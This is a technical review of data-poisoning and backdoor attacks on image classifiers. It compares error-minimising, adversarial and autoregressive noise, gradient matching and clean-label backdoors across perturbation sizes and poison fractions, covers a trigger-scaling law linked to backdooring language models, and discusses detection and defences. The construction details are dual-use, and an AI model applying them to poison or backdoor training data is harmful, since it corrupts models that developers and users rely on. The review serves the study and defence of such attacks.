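The attack could fail because the attacker matches gradients at only one setting of the parameters, while the victim's network passes through thousands of others during training. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step the victim takes also lowers the loss on the mislabelled otter. They can't prove that the gradients will stay aligned, but when they measured the alignment on a ResNet-18, it stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data and turned negative on clean data after an early phase. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from networks much like the one used to make the poisons.

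### Lowering the loss, or raising it

The error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues comes from a different idea. A network learns from its mistakes, so if an image already produces almost no loss, there is little left to learn from it. The data owner therefore solves

min over θ of E[ min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Both levels now push the same quantity down, and clean test images, which were the whole point of the original first line, have vanished from the problem. The owner trains a stand-in network for a few steps, then updates each image by

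x′ ← Π( x′ − α · sign(∇L) ),

and goes back and forth until the network makes hardly any errors on the altered images. The update moves every colour value by a fixed step α in whichever direction lowers the loss. Π is the projection.

Fowl and colleagues do nearly the reverse. They take a network already trained on clean data, with parameters θ* that stay fixed, and solve

max over δ of Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε.

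This is the standard evasion attack, applied to training images. In a second version, they instead lower the loss on a wrong class, using the same wrong class for every image of a given kind, so that the network classifies all the dogs as cats, for example. In both versions, they run 250 steps of projected gradient descent and then publish the images with their original labels.

Raising the loss and lowering it can both ruin a training set, which seems odd. The "nothing to learn" idea can't explain the second method, because networks learn a great deal from these poisons. A ResNet-18 trained on them correctly classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images but only 6.16% of their clean originals. That is worse than guessing, which suggests the network learned something systematically wrong.

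Fowl and colleagues think the added noise contains real features of another class. A dog image pushed towards "cat" carries faint cat features that networks can use and people don't notice. The label still says "dog", so a network trained on the image learns that cat features mean "dog", and later calls a clean cat a dog. Their tests bear this out. The victims confused the same pairs of classes that the attackers had paired up. And when the researchers gave each poisoned image the label that the original network would have assigned to it, accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. (This is no use as a defence, since a victim who could do the relabelling would already have the clean data.)

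Huang and colleagues had tried loss-raising noise on individual images, using 20 steps of projected gradient descent, and found that it didn't work. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, attribute the different outcome to the number of steps. If they are right, running more steps turned an ineffective attack into a highly damaging one without any change in ε.

### Autoregressive noise and the ℓ2 ball

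All three methods need gradients from a trained network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues generate autoregressive perturbations without a network or the images. The attacker generates noise from a rule in which each value is a weighted sum of its neighbours, and uses a different rule for each class.

A one-dimensional version shows how this works. After the first two numbers, each number is half the previous number plus half the one before that. Starting from 4 and 0, the sequence continues 2, 1, 1.5. Starting from −2 and 6, it continues 2, 4, 3. The sequences look unrelated, but one test identifies both: half of any number plus half of the next, minus the one after that, is always 0. A sequence made with a different rule would generally give nonzero results.

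For images, the attacker fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slides a 3 × 3 window across the picture and computes each new value from the eight others in the window, using different weights for each colour channel. The attacker then discards the random border and scales the noise so that its ℓ2 norm is exactly ε, which is 1 on CIFAR-10. The noise is not built up through repeated steps, so it needs only this one rescaling rather than repeated projection.

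Every image gets different noise, but the noise in a class follows one rule, which the layers of a convolutional network can check by sliding a small window over the image. A three-layer network with weights set by hand sorted the noise into classes perfectly. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached 11.75% accuracy on clean images. Versions of the loss-lowering and loss-raising attacks at the same ℓ2 limit left accuracy between 17% and 27%. The same ten rules also worked on images of house numbers and on the larger STL-10 photographs.

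### The shortcut account

These methods might all rely on shortcuts, which in machine learning are features that correlate with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them has learned a shortcut, and fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Noise that differs from class to class could have the same effect. The network would learn to identify dogs by the noise, without needing to learn what a dog looks like, and would then fail on clean photographs.

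Noise that people can hardly see can be easier for a model to learn from than the picture itself. Suppose someone adds one fixed pattern of +8/255 and −8/255 to every CIFAR-10 image in a class. Each colour value shifts by 0.031. If values vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.25, the shift is an eighth of a standard deviation, far too little to identify the class from any single value.

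A classifier can use all 3,072 values at once, though, by adding those where the pattern is positive and subtracting those where it is negative. In that direction, the class moves by the pattern's full ℓ2 length, 1.74, as in the first section's table.

If independent noise is the only variation between images, the standard deviation in that direction is only 0.25, because independent fluctuations largely cancel when added. The class has therefore moved by 1.74 / 0.25 ≈ 7 standard deviations. A boundary halfway between the class's old and new positions would put about one image in 4,000 on the wrong side.

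In general, the pattern shifts the class by √d × ε/σ standard deviations, where d is the number of values in the image, ε is the change to each value and σ is the standard deviation of the values. The shift grows with the size of the image because an ℓ∞ limit keeps each change tiny, but the changes add up. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same invisible pattern would shift the class by about 49 standard deviations.

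Small changes add up across a class only if they shift the images in the same direction. If each of the 5,000 images in a class had its own random pattern, the class average would move by only about 1.74/√5,000 ≈ 0.025, a tenth of a standard deviation. This fits Huang and colleagues' experiments with random noise, in which noise drawn separately for each image did little harm, while one random pattern per class ruined the network from about the fifteenth pass through the data. A victim who stopped training before then could still get a useful model.

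Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to rise and fall together, unlike independent noise. In the extreme case, images differ only in overall brightness, so all 3,072 values move in step with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the added pattern is also a uniform brightening, the spread in its direction is 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 13.9. The shift of 1.74 is then back to an eighth of a standard deviation, so adding up the values gains nothing. A fine checkerboard added to the same images would be perfectly detectable, because changes in overall brightness cancel out in its direction.

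Photographs lie between these cases. They vary a lot in broad, smooth patterns and much less in fine detail, so the true separation may be far below or far above 7, depending on the pattern. For a random mix of pluses and minuses, the variance is on average the same as in the independent case, so 7 is a fair rough estimate for that kind of noise but a poor one for other patterns.

### Evidence for shortcuts

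*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a linear classifier, which only multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, could identify an image's class from the attack's noise alone. It classified the noise from four published attacks with 100% accuracy and the noise from a fifth with 91.5%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a linear classifier reached 49.9%.

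They then tested the converse by making simple noise on purpose. For each class, they drew random numbers clustered around a different point, expanded each number into an 8 × 8 block of pixels, and scaled the result to an ℓ2 norm of about 1.3. Generating this noise requires no network or images and takes under three seconds. A ResNet-18 trained on data with the noise added reached 13.54% accuracy, lower than with error-minimising noise, so linearly separable noise is enough to corrupt a model.

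Without the blocks, the attack failed under ordinary training with random cropping and flipping, even though by the calculation above fine-grained noise should be easier to pick out than blocks, because photographs vary less in fine detail. The attack probably failed because a shift of one pixel scrambles a fine pattern much more than a blocky one.

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues built unlearnable examples using only a linear classifier. They first trained it on the clean images. They then adjusted the noise δ for each image x with two aims, weighted 0.9 and 0.1 respectively: the classifier should predict the label from δ alone, and it should give all ten classes about equal scores on x − δ. They clipped δ to ±8/255 after each step and published x − δ at the end.

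A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 12.77%, against 92.11% when trained on clean ones. Making the noise took about 40 seconds, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and 11 hours for adversarial poisoning in the same tests.

The same paper also tested whether trained networks rely on the noise, by adding noise from training images to randomly chosen test images and checking whether the network predicted the noise's class or the image's class. The prediction matched the noise 96.36% of the time for the paper's own method and 99.52% for autoregressive noise. It matched only about 18% of the time for a variant of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training, which is hard to explain if the network had learned a simple shortcut.

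Keeping the noise within a small norm ball hides this kind of shortcut from a person looking at one picture, but may do little to hide it from software that examines the whole dataset. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, a 2023 paper, detects the noise by checking how well a linear model fits the data. Linear models can't fit clean CIFAR-10 well (the paper puts the ceiling at 46.53%), so a developer who finds that one fits a scraped dataset almost perfectly has good reason to suspect poisoning.

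### Where the account runs out

Autoregressive noise is the clearest counterexample to the idea that poisoning noise works because it is linearly separable. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that a linear classifier correctly classified only 39.58% of this noise, compared with 53.88% of clean images, even though the noise is among the more damaging kinds. Linear separability is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The result is still consistent with a broader explanation, that the noise only has to be easy to learn for the kind of network that trains on it.

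The same paper gives evidence that networks can learn the content of poisoned images as well as the noise. The researchers trained networks on poisoned data, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. A network with random parameters reached 35.97% accuracy after the same retraining, and networks that had learned nothing about the content should have done no better. Networks trained on adversarial poisons reached up to 69.99%, and those trained on autoregressive noise up to 58.73%. Those trained on error-minimising noise reached 39.56%, barely above the baseline. These results suggest that networks trained on error-minimising noise mostly learn the pattern and ignore the picture, while those trained on adversarial poisons learn a lot about the images but attach it to the wrong labels.

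*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial poisons cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.45% to 11.21%, but a two-layer network's only from 56.15% to 55.78%. This is also evidence against the noise being just a linear shortcut, which should fool the simplest networks most easily.

They explain this with the mutual information between a network's internal descriptions of a clean image and its poisoned version, which measures how much one description reveals about the other. In a linear model, the description is just the image, so a small norm ball keeps the two close. A deep network can amplify a small difference from layer to layer until the descriptions have little in common. Across the attacks they tested, larger drops in mutual information tended to go with larger drops in accuracy (rank correlation 0.78). When they added a term to error-minimising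 noise to reduce mutual information further, accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%.

That second result is better evidence than the correlation because it involves an intervention. But mutual information is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions, so the paper had to rely on simplified estimates. Mutual information also describes what has happened inside the network more than it explains why training goes that way.

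In the same year, Liu and colleagues proposed instead that the noise makes deep networks behave more like linear ones. For all eight methods they tested, they found that networks trained on partly poisoned data were easier to fool with a one-step evasion attack, which works best on nearly linear models. But a network that relies on patterns of ±8/255 would presumably be sensitive to other changes of that size whether or not it had become linear, so the test does little to distinguish the two explanations. The shortcut explanation accounts for why faint noise can dominate training, but nobody yet has a complete account of why some noise does much more damage than other noise of the same size.

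### One budget, very different damage

Fowl and colleagues compared poisoning methods by altering every CIFAR-10 training image within 8/255 and training ResNet-18 networks on the results. Three of the methods have not yet been described in this report. TensorClog is designed to make the network's gradients vanish so that training stalls. Gradient alignment adapts gradient matching to cause errors in general. DeepConfuse trains a second network to produce the noise. The table also includes figures from two 2026 papers that repeated some of the attacks at the same limit.

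| Accuracy on clean test images (%) | Fowl and colleagues, 2021 | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 94.6 | 94.5 | 91.5 |
| Random noise, separate for each image | 90.5 | 94.1 | – |
| TensorClog | 84.2 | – | – |
| Gradient alignment | 53.7 | – | – |
| DeepConfuse | 31.1 | – | – |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.9 | 24.2 | 24.8 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 6.3 | 11.2 | 19.1 |

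In the first column, changes of the same permitted size cost anywhere from 4 to 88 percentage points of accuracy. ε alone therefore does not measure an attack. It marks out the region in which the attacker may search, and most of that region is harmless, as the random noise shows. The damage depends on how well the attacker searches. (It also depends on ε, as the next section explains.)

Targeted attacks vary just as widely in success rate. On Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, with 1% of the images poisoned and perturbations limited to 8/255, gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials against a ResNet-18. The four older attacks listed beside it, including Poison Frogs and both clean-label backdoors, never succeeded.

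The same method can vary in strength between studies, even at the same ε. The 2026 papers found adversarial poisoning noticeably weaker than its inventors did, perhaps because they trained their networks differently. The disagreement is much larger for TensorClog. Yu and colleagues ran the official code at its best settings and got an accuracy of 48.07%, compared with 84.24% for Fowl and colleagues. The choice of objective also matters. On ImageNet at 8/255, Fowl and colleagues reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63% by raising the loss in any direction, and to 1.45% by pushing each class towards one particular wrong class. They suspect that the first version pushed most images into a few classes, so the noise carried little information about the label.

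The fraction of the data that is poisoned can matter more than any of this. All the accuracies in the table come from training sets in which every image was altered. When Fowl and colleagues left a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images clean, the network reached 88.23% accuracy, about the same as the 87.90% it reached when trained on the clean fifth alone. A plausible explanation from Liu and colleagues is that the gradients from clean and poisoned images are nearly perpendicular, so training on the poisoned ones hardly interferes with learning from the rest. Gradient matching, which has to move only one prediction, can work with 0.1% of the data, while an availability attack at the same ε can alter 80% and do about as much harm as removing those images would.

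## How does attack strength depend on the size of the perturbation?

In principle a larger ε can only help the attacker, but how much it helps varies between experiments. Halving ε makes the attack fail in some experiments, while tripling it doesn't improve the attack in others.

### Doubling ε when every image is poisoned

Fowl and colleagues tested their adversarial poisoning at two sizes on several kinds of network. Changing every CIFAR-10 training image by up to 4/255 cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 94.6% to 40.1%, and changes of up to 8/255 cut it to 6.3%. The class-targeted columns below are for the version that pushes each class towards one particular wrong class.

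| Accuracy on clean images (%) | No poison | 4/255 | 8/255 | 4/255, class-targeted | 8/255, class-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 92.2 | 53.0 | 11.0 | 28.5 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6 | 40.1 | 6.3 | 23.8 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 94.7 | 41.1 | 7.0 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 94.9 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 20.9 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 92.3 | 34.0 | 6.1 | 20.5 | 7.2 |
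| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.6 | 45.1 | 36.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the five CIFAR-10 networks differ considerably, with VGG19 keeping 53% accuracy and MobileNetV2 only 34%. At 8/255 they all fall near or below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the larger limit hides the differences between them. It also hides the difference between the two versions of the attack, which is clear at 4/255.

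On ImageNet, the attack's objective affects accuracy far more than the size of the perturbation. Doubling ε in the first version lowered accuracy by about 8 points, while switching to the class-targeted version at 4/255 lowered it by more than 41. Fowl and colleagues call a change of 4/255 almost imperceptible, so someone using this method to protect photographs could halve the usual limit and lose very little protection.

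A 4/255 perturbation may be enough on ImageNet partly because the images are larger. By the rough calculation in the previous section, a 4/255 pattern on a 224 × 224 image should stand out more than an 8/255 pattern on a CIFAR-10 image. But ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of image size.

An attacker who controls the whole training set gains little from raising the limit above 8/255. In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Yu and Sakuma (2025) ran older availability attacks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 25/255. Error-minimising noise left a ResNet-18 with 19.2% accuracy, practically the same as the 19.9% that Fowl and colleagues measured at 8/255. Class-targeted adversarial poisoning left it with 8.2%, if anything slightly more than at 8/255.

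### Size in a targeted attack

Geiping and colleagues varied ε and the poison fraction together on ImageNet for their gradient-matching attack, which aims to change one prediction using few poisons. Even with 0.05% of the images poisoned, roughly 640 photographs, and an ε of 8/255, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. They drew ten random targets per experiment and, on ImageNet, trained one network for each, so the true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

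On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, the same attack succeeded in 90% of trials at ε = 16/255. On the benchmark, which limits ε to 8/255, it succeeded in 45%. Halving ε seems to have roughly halved the success rate, though the two experiments also used different targets and training schedules.

The number of optimization steps can affect attack strength as much as ε does. When Geiping and colleagues optimized their poisons for 50 steps instead of 250, with ε still at 16/255, the success rate fell from 91% to 40%.

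They also tried the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on uploaded data without revealing how. They raised ε to 32/255, explaining that an attack on an unknown system needs larger changes. The wrong label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs but was the top guess in only one. A larger ε therefore partly compensates for what the attacker doesn't know, so it is hard to say what ε is sufficient for an attack without also describing the attacker's knowledge.

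### The benchmark: size against everything else

Schwarzschild and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much ε matters relative to other conditions. Before setting the rules of their benchmark, they rebuilt four attacks in settings close to those of the original papers: feature collision (the Poison Frogs attack), convex polytope (Zhu and colleagues, 2019), the clean-label backdoor, and the hidden-trigger backdoor.

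| Attack | Poisons | Limit | What the victim trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | ℓ2 penalty, no maximum | the whole of a small, already trained network |
| Convex polytope | 5 | 25.5/255 | the last layer of a ResNet-18, on 500 images |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | 16/255 | a narrow ResNet, from scratch |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | 16/255 | the last layer of a small network |

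They ran each attack 100 times with randomly chosen targets and classes, whereas the original papers used 10 to 50 trials. Then they changed one condition at a time. A dash in the next table means the baseline already met the condition or the test did not apply.

| Success rate (%) | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
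| Changes limited to 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Data augmentation and SGD | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | – | 80 | 18 |
| Victim pre-trained on other data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | – | 2 |
| Target photograph flipped | 7 | 40 | – | – |

The 8/255 limit made two attacks almost completely ineffective and barely weakened the others. The amount by which each attack's limit was reduced doesn't explain the difference. Convex polytope had its limit cut by more than two thirds and lost 8 points, while the clean-label backdoor had its limit halved and lost 76.

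A more promising explanation is which part of the network the victim retrains. The two attacks that survived both targeted a victim who retrains only the last layer, so the network's internal representation of each poison stays exactly as the attacker planned. In the other two, the whole network changes during training, so a small perturbation may no longer have the effect the attacker computed. Shafahi and Huang saw a similar result in 2018, when attacks on a network's last layer succeeded every time with a limit of only 2/255. However, the four attacks differ in many other ways, so they can't establish that this explanation is correct.

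Feature collision's collapse is also weaker evidence about the effect of ε than it seems. Its baseline had no maximum perturbation, and the attacker began with the 30% blend of the target described earlier, so the experiment compares a partly visible target image with an invisible change. For the clean-label backdoor, the limit applies to the training image after the attacker has added the patch. Cutting ε from 16/255 to 8/255 therefore fades the trigger as well as the noise around it, and either change could have caused the drop.

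The smaller drops may be due to chance. With 100 trials, the standard error of each success rate is between 3 and 5 percentage points. The drops from 88% to 80% and from 69% to 59% are each about one and a half times the standard error of the difference.

For the hidden-trigger backdoor, it isn't even clear that ε changed, because the inconsistency over its baseline limit mentioned earlier remains in the version published at ICML 2021. According to the appendix, the attack "shows no change" under the 8/255 limit, but the accompanying table shows a 10-point drop. A later table, on swapping trigger patterns, uses a baseline of 59%. The 69% and the 59% may come from two runs of the same experiment.

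For each of the four attacks, some change in the victim's training or the attacker's knowledge reduced success at least as much as the 8/255 limit did. For feature collision, the change was using a ResNet-18. For the clean-label backdoor, it was combining ordinary data augmentation (random crops and flips) with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm for image networks. Most developers already augment their data and use a modern network, and few would tell an attacker which network they use.

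The evidence on the training algorithm is weaker than the paper suggests. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam, an alternative that adapts the step size for each parameter. With augmentation in both cases, switching from Adam to SGD lowered convex polytope's success from 37% to 12% but raised feature collision's from 42% to 51%, which is within the margin of error. (The paper's main text also gives convex polytope's figure under SGD as 19.09%, where the appendix has 12%.)

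A backdoor's success also depends on the size of the patch added at test time, which ε doesn't limit. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 20% of the time with a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, 33% with 5 × 5 and 69% with 8 × 8. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 86% to 100% over the same range. It dropped to 2% when the patch's pattern was replaced with the hidden-trigger attack's, shrunk to 3 × 3.

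The finished benchmark combines the stricter conditions, and success rates still range from about 2% to 100% at the same perturbation limit of 8/255. In one task, the victim retrains only the last layer, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. Bullseye polytope, a refinement of convex polytope, succeeded in 85% of those trials when the attacker knew the network and 8.5% when the attacker didn't. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 100% and 10.5%. When the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the same attack averaged about 2% over three networks, and gradient matching averaged 26%.

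### Protecting part of a dataset

Someone who wants to make scraped data useless can rarely alter all of it, and availability attacks work badly when some of the data stays clean, as the previous section mentioned. Huang and colleagues found this with error-minimising noise. When they added the noise to 80% of CIFAR-10, a network trained on all the images reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for one trained on the clean 20% alone. The altered images did not reduce accuracy and may have raised it slightly.

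Altering a person's photographs can protect that person even if the rest of the training set is clean. Fowl and colleagues altered only the face photographs of the people they wanted to protect, with perturbations of up to 8/255. A recognition model's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%, or to 16% when error-minimising noise was used instead. They altered every training photograph of each protected person, and a few clean photographs of the same person from elsewhere would presumably undo much of the effect.

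Yu and Sakuma try to damage a model that also trains on plenty of clean data. They think earlier methods fail because the attacker wants to raise the loss on clean images while the victim's training lowers it on other clean images of the same kind. Their method avoids this conflict by choosing a bad model in advance. To make the bad model, they train a network with random wrong labels on the owner's images and correct labels on the rest. Then they adjust the owner's images, keeping the correct labels, so that ordinary training moves a second network's parameters towards those of the bad model.

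The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after this attack. Without poison it was 94.2%.

| Limit | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16/255 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25/255 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

With perturbations of 8/255, the attack hardly works even when the attacker alters 80% of the images. At 25/255, it does real damage once the attacker alters 40%. Perturbation size matters more when more of the data is poisoned. Going from 8/255 to 25/255 lowers the model's score by 5 points when 20% of the data is poisoned and by 31 points when 80% is. On all four datasets in the study, altering 20% of the images at 25/255 hurts the model more than altering 80% at 8/255.

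A larger ε was not enough to make an attack effective. Yu and Sakuma tested six older methods at the same ε of 25/255, plus a seventh whose perturbation size they couldn't set directly. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, accuracy stayed between 86% and 94% under all seven. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 57.8% when the attacker knew which clean images the victim would add. Fowl and colleagues got 87.9%, about 30 points higher, by training on only the clean fifth of the data, so in this case a developer would do much better to discard the poisoned images.

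If the poisoned images all come from one source, a developer may be able to identify it, because a model trained on that source alone performs very poorly on clean images. Yu and Sakuma found that training a separate model on each source identified the poisoned one every time, though this took extra computation. People may also notice the changes, since a limit of 25/255 is almost the same as the one that produced the noisy aeroplane mentioned earlier.

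### How many poisons is a larger change worth?

In the benchmark's last-layer task, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the limit at 8/255 and raised the number of poisons among the 2,500 images. Feature collision succeeded 23% of the time with 50 poisons, 59% with 100 and 93% with 250. At 250, the attacker has altered every image in one class. Convex polytope's success rate rose more slowly, from 24% to 49%, and neither backdoor attack exceeded 10%. Adding poisons can therefore make up for a tight limit in some attacks but not in others. Gradient matching on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 also showed no clear gain from more poisons. Its success rate for a single target was 90% with 1% of the images poisoned, 95% with 4% and 90% with 6%.

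The share of poisoned data is a poor guide to attack strength. With 1% of the images poisoned and each attack's original settings, enlarging the training set from 500 images to 50,000 raised the clean-label backdoor's success rate from 6% to 92%, with almost all of the increase coming after the number of poisons passed 200. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked out the exchange rate between size and number exactly, for a model much simpler than any of these networks. Their data points come from two classes that form two clouds, one on either side of the origin. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class (π is just a share here, unrelated to 3.14), adds a trigger αv to each point and switches its label to the other class. The vector v has length 1 and gives the trigger's direction,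 so α is its ℓ2 size. At test time the attacker adds the same trigger to a new point. The model is

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

and the sign of f gives the predicted class. With β fixed at 0, this is a linear classifier. The squared term lets the model respond to how far a point lies along some direction u, which is the simplest possible case of feature learning, where a network shapes its own internal description of the data during training.

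The result follows because, when poisoned points are rare, least squares gives each feature a weight roughly proportional to how strongly that feature varies with the label. Let t be a point's position along the trigger's direction, in units of the data's natural spread, and let A be the trigger's size on the same scale. Then t averages 0 over clean points and A over poisoned points.

- In the linear model, the poisons create a weight on t proportional to πA. A trigger at test time moves t by A, so it changes the output by an amount proportional to πA × A = πA².
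- With the squared term, the poisons have t² near A², which creates a weight on t² proportional to πA². A trigger at test time raises t² by about A², so it changes the output by an amount proportional to πA² × A² = πA⁴.

To keep the attack equally successful as π falls, the attacker has to hold πA² or πA⁴ constant. This gives

α ∝ π^(−1/2) without feature learning, and α ∝ π^(−1/4) with it.

An attacker with a hundredth as many poisons needs a trigger 10 times stronger in the linear model but only 3.2 times stronger in the other model. The linear model follows the same rule as the earlier regression example, where one poison at distance M had the same effect as M² poisons at distance 1.

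Seddik and Seddik also derive the success rate. For a rare poison and a strong trigger it approaches

Φ( −S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × r ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, and S is the distance from the origin to the centre of each class, so that the clean accuracy is Φ(S). The fraction r is πA²/(πA² + 2) for the linear model and πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4) with the squared term. As an example, take S = 1.5, which means 93% clean accuracy, and an attacker who wants 90% success.

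| Share of the class poisoned | Trigger needed, linear model | Trigger needed, with the squared term |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

Trigger size is measured in units of natural spread. Because r can't exceed 1, the attack's success rate has a ceiling, about 98.5% here, which is the same for both models. Feature learning only makes that ceiling easier to reach.

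An attacker limited to a norm ball can't enlarge the trigger beyond ε and can only add more poisons. Halving ε means the attacker needs four times as many poisons in the linear model and sixteen times as many with feature learning. In the previous section's rough calculation, a fine ±8/255 pattern on CIFAR-10 shifted images by about 7 units of natural spread. By the formula above, that pattern would need poisons amounting to about 13% of the class in the linear model and 0.5% with feature learning. Both calculations are crude, but they show that a trigger can be strong in the sense of this theory and still be hard to see.

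The trigger's direction also matters. A equals α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where the covariance matrix Σ describes how clean data vary within a class. The trigger can therefore be smallest, for the same effect, in directions where clean data vary least, as with the checkerboard in the previous section. Seddik and Seddik say the opposite in their discussion, but their formula doesn't support that.

The exact result needs strong assumptions:

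- There are two classes with normally distributed noise of the same shape, and effectively unlimited training data.
- The attacker changes the labels of the poisons, and uses the same trigger at the same strength in training and at test time.
- The trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes.
- The direction u already points at the trigger. When the researchers let training choose u, its alignment with the trigger was between 64% and 95% of the maximum.

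Clean-label poisons violate the second assumption. So does the hidden-trigger backdoor, which makes faint changes to the training data but uses a solid patch at test time. The exponents shouldn't be applied to these attacks.

The researchers tested the law on synthetic data rather than actual pictures. They fitted normal distributions to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, then drew training points at random from those distributions. The slopes came out close to −1/2 and −1/4. The tests covered poison fractions from 1% to 36%, well above the tiny fractions that interest most attackers. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained a neural network with its features either frozen or free to change, and the network with free features needed a smaller trigger at every poison fraction. That supports the direction of the effect more than the precise exponent.

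Seddik and Seddik offer their law as a mechanism for the finding that a nearly constant number of documents can backdoor language models of very different sizes, but it explains the finding only in part. For a trigger of fixed strength, both versions of the law require poisons to make up a fixed share of the data, so their number would have to grow with the dataset. If the number stays constant while the clean data grow tenfold, the trigger has to become stronger, though only by a factor of 1.8 with feature learning and 3.2 without.

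### Some targets are much easier than others

All the success rates for targeted attacks in this section are averages, and success varies widely between targets. Geiping and colleagues describe poisoning as volatile, with some images and pairs of classes easier to attack than others. When they ran the Poison Frogs objective against a small network at 32/255, it succeeded 52.5% of the time over ten targets, with a standard error of 12.85 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 41 points between targets. If the attack always worked on half of the targets and never on the other half, the standard deviation would be about 50. The 52.5% average therefore mostly reflects a mix of targets on which the attack nearly always worked and targets on which it hardly ever did.

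Early papers often tested a single pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues reran two of those pairs. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time with frogs and aeroplanes, compared with 92% for random pairs. Convex polytope succeeded 83% of the time with ships and frogs, compared with 88% for random pairs. These differences are modest, and neither of the original pairs was unusually easy.

Success depends much more on the exact photograph. Flipping the target image left to right after the poisons were made cut feature collision's success from 92% to 7%, the same drop as under the 8/255 limit. An attacker who wants a security camera to miss their car can't choose the camera's angle, so a set of poisons that covers several views may help more than a larger ε.

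Covering several targets is harder, though. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned at 16/255, Geiping and colleagues hit a single target 90% of the time, but each of four unrelated targets only 36% of the time. When they poisoned 4%, giving each target as many poisons as the single target had, success rose to only 65%. Different views of one car would resemble each other more than four random pictures do, so they might be easier to cover together.

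Averages over random targets are not very useful to attackers or defenders, because an attacker usually has one image in mind and a defender wants to know which images are most vulnerable. A defender can estimate this before any attack, using only a model trained on clean data. How the model's predictions on a test image change during training helps separate easy targets from hard ones, and the defender can then give the most vulnerable images extra protection. Hard targets are also more informative for comparing attacks, because a weak method can appear effective on a random sample that happens to contain many easy targets.

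## What does a larger perturbation cost in appearance and usefulness?

A larger ε often makes an attack stronger, but it also changes the picture more, which may cause the poisoner three problems. A person may notice the change, a person may no longer want the picture, or the picture may lose its value for legitimate machine use, for instance to a customer who bought it as training data. Papers often treat a small ε as protection against all three problems, but each can occur without the others, and most poisoners care about only one or two.

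### Who cares about which cost

The attacker who wants one bag to pass as safe cares mostly about avoiding notice. The poisoned photographs don't have to look good, as long as a labeller accepts them. But the trained model must still work on other luggage, or its developer will investigate.

People protecting their own photographs care about picture quality, as the first section explained, and don't need secrecy. If a scraper spots the noise and throws the photograph away, they have got what they wanted. (They lose out if the scraper can clean the picture and use it anyway.)

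The third drawback matters to owners who want only some people to be able to train on their data. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the owner publishes altered images, with one noise pattern per class, and privately sends the patterns to authorised users, who subtract them before training. On ImageNet-100, the first 100 classes of ImageNet, five networks averaged 72.78% accuracy when trained on the original images, 6.76% when trained on images altered by up to 4/255, and 72.23% when authorised users removed the noise before training.

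An older scheme, GEAA, also lets authorised users undo the damage, and it restored accuracy to 66.66% in the same tests. But the reported quality score of its protected images corresponds to a typical error of 88 steps out of 255 per colour value, so the published versions would be useless as pictures.

| Poisoner | Must people overlook the change? | Must people still like the picture? | What should happen to machine use? |
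|---|---|---|---|
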